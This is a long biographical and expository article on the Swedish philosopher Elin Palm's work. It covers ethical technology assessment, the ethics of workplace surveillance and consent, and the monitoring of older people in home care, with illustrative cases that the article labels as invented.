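# Elin Palm's career in technology ethics, from KTH to Linköping University

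## Early work at KTH and the method of ethical technology assessment, 2003 to 2006

Elin Palm is a Swedish philosopher who works on the ethics of surveillance, technology and research. She earned her doctorate at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and is now a senior associate professor at Linköping University.

Palm works in applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with practical questions, such as whether an employer may track its staff or what a doctor must tell a patient. Her early work also belongs to technology assessment, which studies the effects of new technologies on industry, the environment and society and looks for ways to steer them. Its usual clients are parliaments and public agencies.

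At KTH, Palm worked in the group around Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher best known for his work on risk. KTH created its Division of Philosophy in 2000. In *Research in Practical Philosophy in Sweden*, Rabinowicz (2009) reports that the division produced about 40 journal articles a year and devoted much of its effort to risk and uncertainty. He drew on a report from Hansson, so this is roughly the group's own description of itself. The KTH philosophers rejected the conventional approach to risk analysis, which weighs total risks against total benefits and ignores who gets which. They wanted to know when it is acceptable to expose one person to a risk because someone else gains more. One answer they explored was a mutual exchange of risks that leaves everybody better off. Such a rule would permit ordinary road traffic, where most people both cause and bear the danger, but would block a scheme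 that exposes one group to all the danger and gives another all the gain. Doctoral students also wrote on traffic safety, radiation protection, trust and paternalism. Rabinowicz lists Palm under the ethics of surveillance.

The division's students wrote their theses as collections of papers for international journals, so a chapter could appear years before the thesis. Many first earned a licentiate, a Swedish research degree that requires about half the work of a doctorate. Docent is a Swedish academic title rather than a post. A faculty confers it on someone who has published a good deal of further research since the doctorate and can show teaching skill.

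### The inspection report of 2003

Palm's first traceable publication, *How Agencies Inspect* (Lindblom, Clausen and colleagues, 2003), is a study of government inspections rather than a work of ethics. The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate wanted to learn how other authorities carried out inspections, and it gave Hansson a grant to find out. Ten people from KTH's philosophy unit wrote the study, among them Palm, Hansson and the lead author Lars Lindblom, later Palm's co-editor. *How Agencies Inspect* compared eight Swedish agencies, responsible for nuclear safety, radiation protection, railways, shipping, aviation, the environment, chemicals and the workplace.

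Lindblom and colleagues drew up 87 questions and answered them from documents and from an interview of about three hours with the head of inspection at each agency, who could then correct the write-up. The agencies differed greatly. An average company could expect thirteen inspections a year from the most active agency and one in about 33 years from the least active. The Chemicals Inspectorate quite often sent companies to the prosecutor, for example over a label in a foreign language only, while the railway and maritime inspectorates kept prosecution for serious offences such as causing an accident. The aviation authority argued for leniency on the grounds that fewer people would report incidents if their reports led to court. The researchers still thought these differences unsatisfactory from a legal point of view.

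Six of the eight agencies also required companies to inspect themselves. Sweden had introduced self-inspection on a large scale without any major evaluation, so the KTH group concluded that nobody knew whether it made anyone safer.

The KTH group acknowledged that the interviews captured each agency's official view of itself, and called the study exploratory. Because it has ten authors, it is also weak evidence of Palm's own views. It does show that, three years before her best-known paper, she belonged to a group of philosophers who interviewed practitioners about how they worked.

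### What Palm and Hansson proposed

That willingness is central to *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)* (Palm and Hansson, 2006), a sixteen-page article in *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*. The article later became the first essay of Palm's doctoral thesis, *The Ethics of Workspace Surveillance*.

In the paper, Palm and Hansson observed that new technologies often create ethical problems that nobody has met before, and that society often needs many years to absorb a new technology fully. Technology assessment was the obvious place to deal with such problems, but according to *Beyond checklists* (Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, 2015), assessment bodies in Europe and the United States had studied quantifiable risks to safety, health and the environment and largely ignored ethics. Palm and Hansson therefore proposed a form of assessment with ethics as its subject, which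 they called ethical technology assessment (eTA).

Ethical technology assessment is meant to identify adverse effects early, because a prototype is cheaper to change than a product that millions of people own. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, adds that early warning gives users and policymakers time to prepare. But an early assessor knows very little. At the research stage there may be only a technique and no device to examine, so any claim about its social effects is close to guesswork.

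Palm and Hansson responded to this by having the assessment continue throughout development, so that mistaken early guesses can be corrected as better information becomes available. In Brey's reading, the assessor keeps examining what developers are currently doing and reports back to them and to policymakers, rather than trying to predict the distant future.

This is also why developers have such a large part in the method. They know what the technology can do and what they plan to do next, and an ethicist without that knowledge may criticise a technology that nobody is developing. Developers are also the people who can act on a warning. In Brey's reconstruction of the procedure, the assessor uses information from developers and existing technology assessments to identify the technology's expected features or consequences, then compares these with ethical concepts and principles to find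 possible conflicts. The findings can lead to design changes or inform a political decision. *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment* (2020) likewise describes eTA as a complement to existing assessment that focuses on what people already know about the technology.

Palm and Hansson wanted such assessments to be open to different perspectives and solutions, and not to depend on any one moral theory. This has a practical advantage, though it may not have been their reason. An assessment built only on utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences for welfare, would be of little use to anyone who rejects that theory. A utilitarian and a defender of individual rights will disagree about why privacy matters, but both can agree that a bedroom camera raises a question of privacy. Hansson's group had been criticising conventional risk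 analysis for its dependence on utilitarianism.

Because eTA is not tied to an ethical theory, it has no general rule for resolving conflicts between considerations such as safety and privacy. It helps people find problems, but they have to settle them by other means.

### The nine points, applied to one case

The practical core of the method is a checklist of nine points. The headings below are in Palm and Hansson's words. Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026) invented the case discussed under them, in *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, to discuss technology for older people. Neither paper applies the nine points to the case, so the text under each heading only illustrates how an assessor might do so.

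Helena is 81 and lives alone in a cottage outside town. After she falls, her children, who live far away, want her to accept a video camera in the living room, a pill box that records whether she takes her medicine, and a smartwatch that shows where she is. Helena refuses and does not explain why. She has not told her children about her relationship with a neighbour, and she often skips her morning diabetes dose when she feels unwell. The children tell her to choose between the devices and residential care. Suppose the company behind the system had brought in an ethicist at the prototype stage.

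1. *Dissemination and use of information.* The system produces pictures, a record of doses and a trail of locations. The ethicist needs to learn from the developers who can see each of these, how long the company keeps them, and whether it could sell them to an insurer.
2. *Control, influence and power.* Somebody can switch the camera off. If that is the account holder, and the account holder is Helena's son, the designers have settled a family dispute in his favour without knowing that it existed.
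3. *Impact on social contact patterns.* Helena has grown fond of her children's regular visits. A camera gives them a reason to come less often.
4. *Privacy.* The camera would expose the neighbour, and the pill box the skipped doses. There is some overlap with the first point, but a camera can intrude on Helena even if its pictures go to nobody outside the family.
5. *Sustainability.* Batteries, and hardware that becomes waste when the company ends its support. This is trivial for one cottage and less so for a million.
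6. *Human reproduction.* Nothing, as far as one can tell.
7. *Gender, minorities and justice.* Price will decide who gets the system, and design will decide who can use it. Kiran and colleagues mention telecare devices that signal by beeping and so exclude old people who cannot hear the beeps.
8. *International relations.* Very little, unless the recordings go to servers abroad and come under another country's law.
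9. *Impact on human values.* If monitoring becomes normal, an old person who declines it may start to look irresponsible, and families may start to think of checking a screen as a way of looking after someone.

A designer could act on several items on this list, for example by giving Helena her own off switch or a sensor that detects falls without taking pictures. The list does not establish whether the children are entitled to insist.

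Palm and Hansson's dialogue with developers would also miss some facts, since only Helena could have told the ethicist about the neighbour or the skipped doses. Moerenhout and colleagues object that eTA gives no guidance on how to involve the people a technology affects, and they think an assessor could miss the strain on family carers, the risk of isolation and the disagreement between Helena and her children. They are probably right about the disagreement, but the objection seems too harsh about isolation, since the third point leads directly to it. *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment* describes eTA as involving various interest groups, but for this it cites a later work by other authors alongside the 2006 paper, so the feature may be a later addition.

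### Brey on foresight and the missing values

Brey, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, had a largely favorable view of eTA. He called it one of the first ethical approaches aimed explicitly at emerging technologies and thought it looked workable. His main complaint was that Palm and Hansson do not specify what an assessor should learn from developers and existing assessments, how to obtain that knowledge, or how to use it in an ethical analysis.

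Brey's underlying concern is how to foresee ethical problems. He separates three levels at which they arise: the technology itself (such as techniques for recognising faces), the artefacts people build with it (a doorbell camera), and the applications, or uses in particular settings (a landlord who logs a tenant's visitors). He agrees with Palm and Hansson that engineers are the best source on the technology itself. For artefacts and applications, he thinks an ethicist needs proper forecasting, which starts with existing futures studies and then adds surveys and round tables with engineers, forecasters, historians and sociologists of technology, and marketing experts. He adds that eTA seems to move in small steps and has a shorter time-frame than rival methods that use long-range scenarios.

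Palm and Hansson chose the short time-frame deliberately. They asked for continuous assessment, and an assessor who returns every few months does not need a twenty-year forecast, provided that bad uses show up while the design can still change. Brey's criticism has merit because some bad uses may not show up in time. The engineers who built Helena's camera could know its exact resolution and still not foresee that a worried son would make it a condition of her staying at home. Such harms come from how a technology is applied, and they may appear only after the product has sold. The criticism that eTA is vague has also persisted. Fourteen years after Brey, Moerenhout and colleagues complained that eTA leaves open how ethicists and developers should organise their collaboration.

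Brey also found the checklist too short. He thought it lacked autonomy, human dignity, informed consent and distributive justice, and he doubted that even a much longer list would catch everything. But the seventh point includes "justice", which weakens his claim about distributive justice. Autonomy fits reasonably well under "control, influence and power". Dignity could go under "impact on human values", but that heading is so broad that an assessor is likely to overlook dignity unless she already has it in mind. Only informed consent is clearly missing. In Helena's case it may be the most important question, since consent given under threat of residential care means little.

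### Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek on fixed checklists

Kiran and colleagues made the more fundamental criticism: they doubted that a list of topics drawn up in advance is the right kind of tool. They called Palm and Hansson's plea for ethics in technology assessment important and timely, but set out three problems with the method.

Critics first object that eTA's focus on adverse effects hides the moral benefits a technology may bring. Their example is telecare, in which nurses look after patients at a distance. A nurse who cannot see the patient cannot make hasty judgements from visible signs of age, gender or ethnicity, and an assessor who looks only for harm would never record this benefit. Palm and Hansson do say that eTA is for identifying adverse effects, but the headings on their checklist are neutral. "Impact on social contact patterns", for example, can cover gains as well as losses,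 so an assessor could correct this fault without changing the list.

Next, they argue that an assessor who uses a checklist judges new technology by fixed principles, even though technology changes those principles. The contraceptive pill separated sex from procreation, which they say contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. Someone who had assessed the pill by the sexual morality of the day would have used a standard that the pill was about to change. In their view, such approaches often remain outside the development of technology.

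Palm and Hansson asked for a continuing dialogue with developers, so their method is not "external" in the sense that the ethicist stands outside the laboratory and hands in a judgement. Moerenhout and colleagues, who otherwise repeat Kiran's objections, say that the checklist was not a box-ticking exercise. Calling its nine points fixed principles and rules is also an exaggeration, since points such as "privacy" and "sustainability" are topics that do not imply a verdict.

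But "external" can also mean that the standards of judgement come from outside and stay fixed while the technology develops, and in that sense the objection has force. Under the ninth point, an assessor can note that values may change, but the point includes no advice on whether to judge by the old values or the new ones. It is not obvious that anyone has such advice, though. If the standards change with the technology, an assessor needs some reason to call a given change an improvement rather than mere habituation.

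The third problem is uniformity, since the method applies the same list to every technology and every kind of user. Kiran and colleagues mention heart patients who would not use a mobile monitor on public transport because its beeps would reveal their illness to other passengers. No assessor would have predicted this from a general list. A heading that does not apply, like human reproduction in Helena's case, takes an assessor only a minute. The damage comes from local problems that are not on the list, which an assessor finds by watching or asking users.

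Their alternative, ethical-constructive technology assessment, replaces assessment with what they call accompaniment. Ethicists, designers and users think through how a device will shape people's habits, responsibilities and sense of themselves, both during design and once it is in use. They also consider non-users, because a person without a mobile phone still lives among people who expect an instant reply. The aim is to work out how a technology could have a desirable place in society, rather than to accept or reject it. This approach examines a technology in more depth than the nine headings do, but it requires far more of everyone involved, and its proponents concede that there is no established method for anticipating such effects in a specific technology.

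### Hansson's later position

In *Ethics and technology assessment*, a chapter in a handbook on the field, Hansson (2024) still recommends ethical checklists for bringing ethics into technology assessment, along with ethical matrices (tables that set the groups affected against the values at stake) and ethical risk analysis. Recommending the checklist alongside other tools partly answers the complaint that it is too thin to work alone.

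If anything, Hansson moved away from Brey on foresight. In *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017), a chapter in a volume Hansson edited, Brey still named uncertainty about the future as the field's main problem. Hansson complains that ethicists have too often focused on unrealistic scenarios with little practical relevance, and he wants them to learn from technology assessment to keep to reasonably plausible developments, which is close to the 2006 position.

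He also lists conflicts of interest among the ethical problems of assessment itself. Moerenhout and colleagues raise the same problem for eTA, arguing that an ethicist paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, and that one who cannot stop a bad decision may only improve the product's reputation. Both risks are especially high for an assessor who works as closely with developers as Palm and Hansson wanted. Palm did not co-write the 2024 chapter, so it is evidence of Hansson's view, not hers.

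## The doctoral thesis on surveillance at work, 2005 to 2009

Palm had chosen surveillance as her subject before the eTA paper came out. She took her licentiate degree in 2005 with *Ethical Aspects of Workplace Surveillance*, which is number nine in *Dissertations*, KTH's official list of theses from the philosophy division. She was still a doctoral student that year when she and Hansson edited a 192-page volume of conference papers on privacy at work.

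In *The Ethics of Workplace Privacy*, Hansson and Palm (2005) responded to new medical tests that revealed details of workers' biology, the growing number of people working under cameras, and computers that kept detailed records of what employees did on them. The editors asked whether the trend towards more humane workplaces had ended, which kinds and degrees of surveillance are acceptable, and how policymakers could regulate them.

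*The Ethics of Workplace Privacy* drew contributors from computer ethics, medical ethics and moral philosophy. Gerard de Vries wrote on genetic screening, and Marja Sorsa and Karel Van Damme on genetic testing. Simon Rogerson and Mary Prior wrote on monitoring technology, and Colin Bennett on employees who move around for their work. Hansson's chapter dealt with discrimination and inequality. Palm's chapter was "The Dimensions of Privacy", and she later proposed a "dimensional analysis" in her doctoral thesis.

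In his chapter for the volume, *The Importance of Workplace Privacy*, Brey (2005) criticized definitions of privacy that refer only to information. A burglar violates a home's privacy mainly by disturbing it, whatever he learns there. Brey therefore separated access to information from physical intrusion, and added "informed control", the use of private knowledge to steer someone. His example is a landlord who puts cameras in his tenants' flats and cuts off the electricity when he sees them break the house rules. Palm also came to think that privacy at work involves more than data, though she relied on a different theory.

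### The thesis and its date

KTH lists Palm's doctoral thesis under 2008, as number 26 in its official series, but Palm dates it to 2007 in *Information Security*, an abstract on the ethics of data collection. The official series is the better authority. Palm may have written the abstract before her defence or given the year of printing.

KTH's list also has "Workplace" in the title instead of Palm's "Workspace". Her word suits people who work in a van, in a client's home or in their own home.

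In the four essays that follow the eTA paper in *The Ethics of Workspace Surveillance*, Palm discusses two points from that paper's checklist, privacy and "control, influence and power".

### Essay II: why privacy at work matters

Palm concludes in Essay II that employees need protection for both informational privacy (control over who can access information about them) and local privacy (control over access to the space they are in). She bases both needs on personal autonomy, a person's ability to form and act on her own plan of life.

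In *Informationssäkerhet och personlig integritet*, a lecture to KTH students apparently from April 2009, Palm explained how privacy supports autonomy. People manage their relationships by deciding who knows what about them. An employee may tell a colleague about her divorce but not tell her manager. If the manager reads her messages, she can no longer decide how close she and the manager are. Local privacy also supports autonomy, because someone under constant observation keeps adjusting to what others think of her and needs to withdraw now and then to work out what she wants.

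Local privacy in Palm's sense requires only an area where a person can reasonably expect others to leave her and her belongings alone, such as a locker or the cab of a lorry. It need not involve property or a separate room, so employees can have local privacy in a building their employer owns.

The theory comes from the philosopher Beate Roessler's *The Value of Privacy* (2005). Palm used it in *Securing workplace privacy* to criticise the law. Even countries with strict rules, such as Austria, Germany, Norway and Sweden, mainly regulated the use of personal data. A supervisor watching from a glass office above the shop floor creates no data, but the workers below cannot get out of sight. Palm also thought the protection of data was too narrow, because legislators concentrated on obviously sensitive facts such as religion or sexual orientation. In her lecture she extended this concern to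 trivial information and to information that becomes sensitive only when someone combines it with other records.

Palm's case for local privacy is convincing against continuous monitoring, especially monitoring that follows people home. Its implications are less clear for an office worker who is filmed for eight hours but still has her evenings to think about her life. The appeal to autonomy does not settle how much unobserved time such a worker needs at work.

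Roessler also recognised decisional privacy, meaning control over one's own choices. In *Securing workplace privacy* Palm wanted the law to protect this too, and expected that to reduce the need for codes of fair bargaining between employers and staff. In the thesis she defends only Roessler's other two kinds of privacy. She may have found decisional privacy hard to apply to employment because, as she noted, anyone who takes a job hands over some discretion to the employer.

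Her complaint about the law is still current. According to *Imprisoned at Work*, a 2025 article in *The Modern Law Review*, lawyers most often analyse employee monitoring in terms of informational privacy, and so leave out other values that monitoring affects.

### Essay III: what an applicant's consent is worth

Even if employees have a claim to privacy, they may give it up by signing a contract. In Essay III, Palm asks when signing such a contract makes surveillance morally acceptable.

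Palm begins with a change in the labour market. When monitoring was expensive, most employees had some privacy without asking for it, but once it is cheap and common, applicants who want privacy have to negotiate for it before they start work. The spread of monitoring since then supports the premise. A presentation from Charles Sturt University in Australia includes surveys in which the share of businesses with monitoring software rose from 10% before the pandemic to 30% by 2021. Another survey found that 60% of employers with remote staff used such software in 2022.

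Most job applicants are in a poor position to negotiate because they need the job more than the employer needs them, an imbalance Palm calls a dependency asymmetry. An applicant who objects to workplace cameras risks losing the offer to the next person on the list. An applicant's signature therefore shows that she preferred the job with cameras to no job, but it is poor evidence that she finds the cameras acceptable.

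Palm also drew on the social theorist Jon Elster, whose *Sour Grapes* is about people who stop wanting what they cannot get. A warehouse worker who has never seen a job without tracking may sincerely say that she does not mind it. Nobody has threatened or deceived her, so her consent would pass the usual tests. Writing about data collection in general in *Information Security*, Palm argues that one must look at the circumstances in which people consent before deciding what their consent justifies.

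Palm proposes correcting the imbalance and setting stricter requirements for contractual consent. This could mean requiring employers to describe all monitoring before an applicant signs, or having a union negotiate it for everyone so that no single applicant has to object. Disclosure alone would achieve little, because a well-informed applicant with no other offer still depends on the employer.

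The same difficulty now arises with algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks and evaluates staff. Stockholm University's *Regulation of AI in the workplace* (2024) describes a legal study by Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam, who also considers how the imbalance of power affects workers' consent.

### Persson's criteria from the employment contract

Anders J. Persson had already given another answer to the question of consent in his KTH doctoral thesis, *Workplace Ethics*, which he completed in 2006. He had also written a chapter for the 2005 volume. In 2003, he and Hansson had published an article on ethical criteria for privacy at work, which PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists under the *Journal of Business Ethics*.

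In the first paper of the thesis, Persson and Hansson hold that employees have a prima facie right to privacy, meaning one that weightier moral principles can override. These principles follow, explicitly or implicitly, from the employment contract. A bus company could argue that a driver's contract implies a duty to passengers that justifies alcohol tests, but an accounting firm would find that argument much harder to make. Persson then applied the criteria to monitoring, genetic testing and drug testing.

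Unlike Persson and Hansson, who ask what the contract implies, Palm asks how the parties came to sign it. From her position, their criteria have a weakness because the employer usually drafts the contract and can write into it the interests that will later override the employee's privacy.

Persson saw part of this problem. In a later paper in the thesis, he denied that free choice and established institutions are enough to justify an employment contract. He also doubted that anyone can draw a definite line between voluntary and non-voluntary agreements at work, and added that even with such a line, we would not know how much voluntariness matters. This is awkward for Palm, because if Persson is right, nobody knows how much improving consent matters morally. Her approach is still easier to act on, since a legislature can require disclosure or collective bargaining without first settling how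 much voluntariness matters.

### Essay IV: may an employee sell her privacy?

In Essay IV, Palm asks whether it should be morally permissible for an applicant to give up her privacy for higher pay if the imbalance were gone and she had several good offers. She approaches the question by considering the most extreme bargain of this kind.

Some libertarians hold that people own themselves and may therefore sell themselves into slavery, provided they do so voluntarily. Robert Nozick accepted this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which Palm cites in *Securing privacy at work* (2009). Someone who agrees with Nozick is unlikely to object to an employee selling access to her inbox.

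Palm concludes that not even an orthodox libertarian can justify trading away a social good like liberty. This depends largely on liberty being social. People could sell it if it were purely a personal possession, but if they can only maintain it together, each sale affects others who never agreed to it. Palm thought of privacy in a similar way, and in her lecture and in *Information Security* she cites Priscilla Regan's view that people have a shared interest in it. For example, when nine out of ten job applicants accept tracking, the employer has little reason to bargain with the tenth, who may also look as if she has something to hide.

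A committed libertarian would probably not be persuaded. He could reply that workers who accept low pay also weaken the position of others, without violating anyone's rights. Even a sound case against slavery contracts would not settle the question of privacy, because a monitored employee, unlike a slave, can resign.

So Palm needs a separate argument about privacy. She holds that employees should not be allowed to give up informational privacy, because doing so could harm their future selves.

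The objection to a ban is that it is paternalistic. On this view, an adult who prefers a higher salary to a private inbox knows her own circumstances, and a ban replaces her judgement with a philosopher's. Palm's colleagues at KTH knew such arguments well, since Kalle Grill had written his licentiate thesis, *Anti-paternalism*, there in 2006.

Palm's appeal to future selves can answer the charge of paternalism if a person's later self counts, to some degree, as somebody else, because stopping one person from harming another is not paternalism. Derek Parfit had defended a similar view of later selves in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For example, a woman of 25 might let her employer collect data on her sleep and mood in return for a bonus. At 45 she applies for a senior post, and the old records suggest a period of depression. Her older self is then harmed by a deal her younger self made, and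 the bonus is already spent.

As it stands, the argument would forbid too much. Roofers harm their future selves by damaging their knees, but few people would ban roofing. To single out privacy, Palm needs to show how giving it up differs from other bad bargains, and the best candidate is that information is hard to take back. An employee regains her local privacy when the company removes the camera, but nobody can make a former manager forget a diagnosis. If harmless facts can become sensitive in combination, as Palm believed, the employee also cannot know what she is giving up. That is a good reason to restrict such deals, but it may only justify a time limit on storage and a ban on reuse, which would leave the employee free to make the bargain.

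### Essay V: finding the least intrusive system

After discussing what employees may agree to, Palm considers in Essay V what employers should install. She accepts that monitoring always has some negative effects. Her dimensional analysis separates the ways in which a form of surveillance intrudes on privacy, so that an employer can compare the alternatives and choose the least intrusive.

In her KTH lecture, Palm listed four dimensions of privacy: territorial (her word there for local privacy), physical, informational and decisional. The table below applies them to an invented case, and its entries illustrate the method rather than report Palm's findings. A lift repair company has put satellite trackers in its vans. The system records each van's position every 30 seconds, day and night, shows it live to a manager and keeps it for two years. The company wants to send the nearest technician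 when someone is stuck in a lift, and to prove arrival times to customers.

| Dimension | How the tracker intrudes | A less intrusive design |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Technicians take their breaks in the van, and the manager can see where and for how long | The tracker switches off during breaks and after work |
| Physical | Hardly at all, unless the company adds a camera that checks drivers for tiredness | No camera |
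| Informational | Two years of stops can reveal visits to a clinic, a mosque or a union office | The system keeps arrival times and deletes routes |
| Decisional | The manager can question every detour | The manager sees positions only when an emergency call comes in |

The company therefore installed much more than the two purposes require. A system that locates the vans when an emergency call arrives and records when a technician reaches a customer would serve both. If the company also wanted to recover stolen vans, the requirements would change, so an assessor has to establish the purpose first. In *Information Security*, Palm likewise put the purpose of data collection first on her list of things to investigate, before the type of data and the possibility of consent.

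Designs are harder to compare when one is better on one dimension and worse on another. For example, a live map that stores nothing interferes with a technician's breaks, while a hidden log that nobody opens for a year threatens her information. The four dimensions show how the designs differ, but an assessor still has to decide which intrusion is worse. The technicians are the obvious people to ask, and Palm later assessed a monitoring system among home helpers in *An interactive ethical assessment of surveillance‐capable software within the home‐help service sector* (2013).

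### The two articles of 2009

Palm took the subjects of Essays II and III further in two journal articles. In *Privacy Expectations at Work* (Palm, 2009), published in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, she argued against the habit of equating the private sphere with the home. Work is a semi-public area, and she thought philosophers had not examined it enough. She first described what privacy employees need at work, then gave the moral reasons for protecting it. This order helps her case, because an employer who rejects her theory of autonomy still has to deal with the needs she describes. She wanted to give legislators and those who write workplace codes a broader concept of privacy that includes local privacy.

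*Securing privacy at work* followed in *Ethics and Information Technology* on 2 October 2009. Palm now assumed that employees have reasonable expectations of privacy, and asked how they could secure those expectations against a stronger party. She used the term "contextualized consent" for consent judged by the circumstances in which a person gave it. On this view, a contract is ethically acceptable only if those circumstances were good enough.

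She cites the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for medical research on people. Under a provision that closely fits her problem, someone independent should ask for a patient's consent when the patient depends on the doctor running the study. A job applicant has no such person unless a union takes on the role.

The article still gives Palm's affiliation as KTH's Department of Philosophy.

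## Linköping and the surveillance of care workers, patients and migrants, 2010 to 2020

Palm moved to Linköping University some time after October 2009, when she still gave KTH as her affiliation. By 2011 she was at Linköping's Centre for Applied Ethics, the address given in *Who Cares?*, her article about home care. She was probably there by 2010, because an article she published that November was part of a European project involving Linköping ethicists. The exact date of her move, her first post there and the year she became docent remain unconfirmed. Linköping University's *Elin Palm* gives none of these.

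Palm again gave the Centre for Applied Ethics as her affiliation in 2012, and the Swedish version of Linköping University's page on her lists a 2024 chapter in a series from the division of Philosophy and Applied Ethics. Some accounts place her at the Department of Thematic Studies, but her affiliations do not support this.

Anders Nordgren, a professor of bioethics, became the centre's director in 2007, according to Linköping University's *Anders Nordgren*. His colleague Göran Collste ran the master's programme in applied ethics and later edited a book on ethics and communication that includes a chapter by Palm. Both men worked on PHM-Ethics, a project funded by the European Commission on personal health monitoring, which uses devices to track a person's health or activity, often at home.

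Palm wrote *Who Cares?* as part of the project. The project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists her 2010 article and two of her 2011 conference papers among the results.

### Cameras in the bedroom

After writing at KTH about people who sign an employment contract, Palm turned to people who may be too frail to refuse monitoring they are offered. In *När vården flyttar hem till dig* ("When care moves home to you"), Palm (2010) discussed Nattpatrullen ("Night Patrol"), a night-vision camera that several Swedish municipalities were about to install in old people's bedrooms. Home-help staff could look in at any hour without waking the client and quickly find someone who had fallen out of bed. The camera would also save money and reach people in remote areas. Its developer offered it as a voluntary addition to ordinary visits.

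Palm doubted that camera monitoring would stay voluntary. If it is as safe and cheap as the developer claims, it may well become the standard form of care. An old woman who asks for a visit instead, because she does not want to be on camera in bed, would then be asking for a larger share of a limited budget at other clients' expense, and her privacy would become a luxury.

The client's consent may not settle the matter either. Palm applies Elster's point about sour grapes here too, arguing that a client who suspects that visits are expensive may persuade herself that she never minded the camera. Palm considers the reply that this client's stronger preference is not to be a burden, and that this preference should count. She rejects it because, in her view, care exists to serve the client's interests, and avoiding being a burden is not a reasonable interest. This seems too dismissive, since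 plenty of people sincerely care about not burdening others, and Palm herself warns in the same article against deciding for old people what they want. Still, she is right that staff should clearly explain the alternatives and the client's rights, so that the client does not have to guess which answer the municipality wants.

Palm also wanted consent to be a continuing conversation. People who agree to sensors in their walls and floors may forget about them within a few months because the sensors are out of sight. They may also have agreed to each sensor separately, but not to what the sensors together reveal about their habits.

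Palm thought that monitoring could give people more privacy or freedom, as well as take privacy away. Home care spares patients from sharing rooms and overhearing each other's conversations with doctors, as they do in hospital. Some people might prefer a robot to a home helper when they need assistance in the toilet. If residents with dementia had implanted tags, a care home could leave its doors unlocked.

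Palm cared most about whether a device replaces human contact or adds to it. Critics had called Paro, a robot seal that responds to stroking, a deception. Palm agreed if staff used it in place of company, but she saw no obvious problem if it stood in for a pet that allergies ruled out. Her test is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because a municipality can introduce a camera as an extra and later cut visits, a risk Palm raised herself.

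### What relatives owe

In *Who Cares?* Palm turned to the people who live with patients monitored at home. Monitoring can make patients less dependent on nurses and other professionals but more dependent on relatives, although planners and manufacturers promised that it would make them independent. A stroke patient who goes home early needs help there, and someone on a ventilator needs a person who can run the machine. The helper is often a spouse, who may also be old and frail. Palm cites research showing that care providers had not always asked the people in the house before installing such equipment.

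Palm holds that spouses owe each other care because they have promised to support each other, but only up to the point where giving it would stop them from living a decent life of their own. In her view, unmarried partners owe each other care only if they have explicitly promised it.

Adult children are the difficult case. Laws that make them responsible for their parents usually rest on reciprocity, the idea that children should look after the parents who looked after them. The philosopher Norman Daniels objects that parents took on duties by choosing to have children, but the children made no such choice, so they owe their parents no more as adults than they owe anyone else in need. Qingjie Wang, drawing on Confucian ethics, replies that some duties come from belonging to a family and do not require consent. Robert Goodin argues that parents are especially vulnerable to their own children,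 mostly emotionally, and that the children are in the best position to see what their parents need.

Palm accepts Goodin's observation but not his conclusion. A daughter may well be the first to notice that her father has stopped eating properly. Palm thinks she should then make sure he gets help, for example by contacting the municipality and checking that the home helper turns up. She does not have to cook for him and wash him herself, because she may have children and a job, and his needs do not automatically come before theirs or hers. Following Nel Noddings, a philosopher of care, Palm also holds that nobody should expect a child to look after a parent who abused her.

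The line between arranging care and giving it is not firm. The daughter is excused from giving care because of the burden, but a year of telephone calls to agencies can be a heavier burden than cooking on Sundays. A duty merely to arrange help may also come to nothing where there is nobody to call, as in southern Europe, where Palm notes that relatives' care takes the place of public care. Her view of unmarried couples is harder to defend. She bases children's duties on emotional ties and requires no promise, yet a man who has lived with his partner for thirty years apparently owes her no care unless he has promised it.

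Palm wants better terms for unpaid carers, whatever duties relatives may have to provide care. She treats an agreement to care for someone as an open-ended contract. Since nobody can know at the start what it will involve or how long it will last, she argues that carers must be able to refuse particular tasks and to withdraw. Professionals should also find out what carers can manage, train them on the equipment and limit their workload. This resembles Palm's contextualized consent for employees, extended to people who have neither wages nor a union.

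Palm also disputed the economics of home care. It looks cheap because planners leave out lost jobs, unpaid work and damaged health, and she thought it would no longer be seen as a low-cost alternative if they counted these. She gave no calculation, so her argument is a good reason to check the savings but does not show that there are none.

In *A Declaration of Healthy Dependence* (2012), Palm examined what care planners, care providers and technology developers meant by "independence", asked whether it is a reasonable aim for health care, and called for a right to healthy dependence. *Who Cares?* already shows the problem with the word. A man whose sensors report to a clinic and whose wife looks after his oxygen supply still depends on the clinic and his wife, even though a nurse no longer visits. A right to depend on others raises the question of who must provide the care. Because Palm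 asks so little of relatives, the duty would have to fall mainly on public services.

### From a checklist to interviews

In 2006 Palm and Hansson had given assessors a checklist, but PHM-Ethics held that no checklist drawn up in advance is enough. According to CORDIS, its method kept only an open list of values: privacy, autonomy, informed consent and freedom of choice, justice, and quality of life, care and personal relations. Brey had noted that informed consent was missing from the 2006 checklist.

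The main tool was a cycle of interviews. An assessor asks everyone affected by a device what they think of it and has them respond to anonymous comments from other interviewees. After the last interview, she returns to the first person, who can then answer objections raised since the first interview.

In her 2010 article, Palm described a dispute over cochlear implants for children, to which Rob Reuzel had applied interactive assessment. Doctors regarded deafness as a defect that an implant could correct, while organisations of deaf people regarded it as a trait of a minority with its own language. Developers were the main partners in the 2006 method, and an assessor who spoke only to them could easily have missed this disagreement.

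Under the CORDIS summary, the assessor should continue until there is consensus but should not make consensus a preset goal, so it is unclear when she may stop. The two instructions are compatible if consensus means only terms that everybody can live with for the time being. Even then, a frail client may agree because she sees no alternative, which is the difficulty Palm had found with the bedroom camera. The summary's passage on voluntary monitoring closely follows Palm's 2010 article, including the Night Patrol and the image of care resources as a cake, so Palm very likely supplied the passage.

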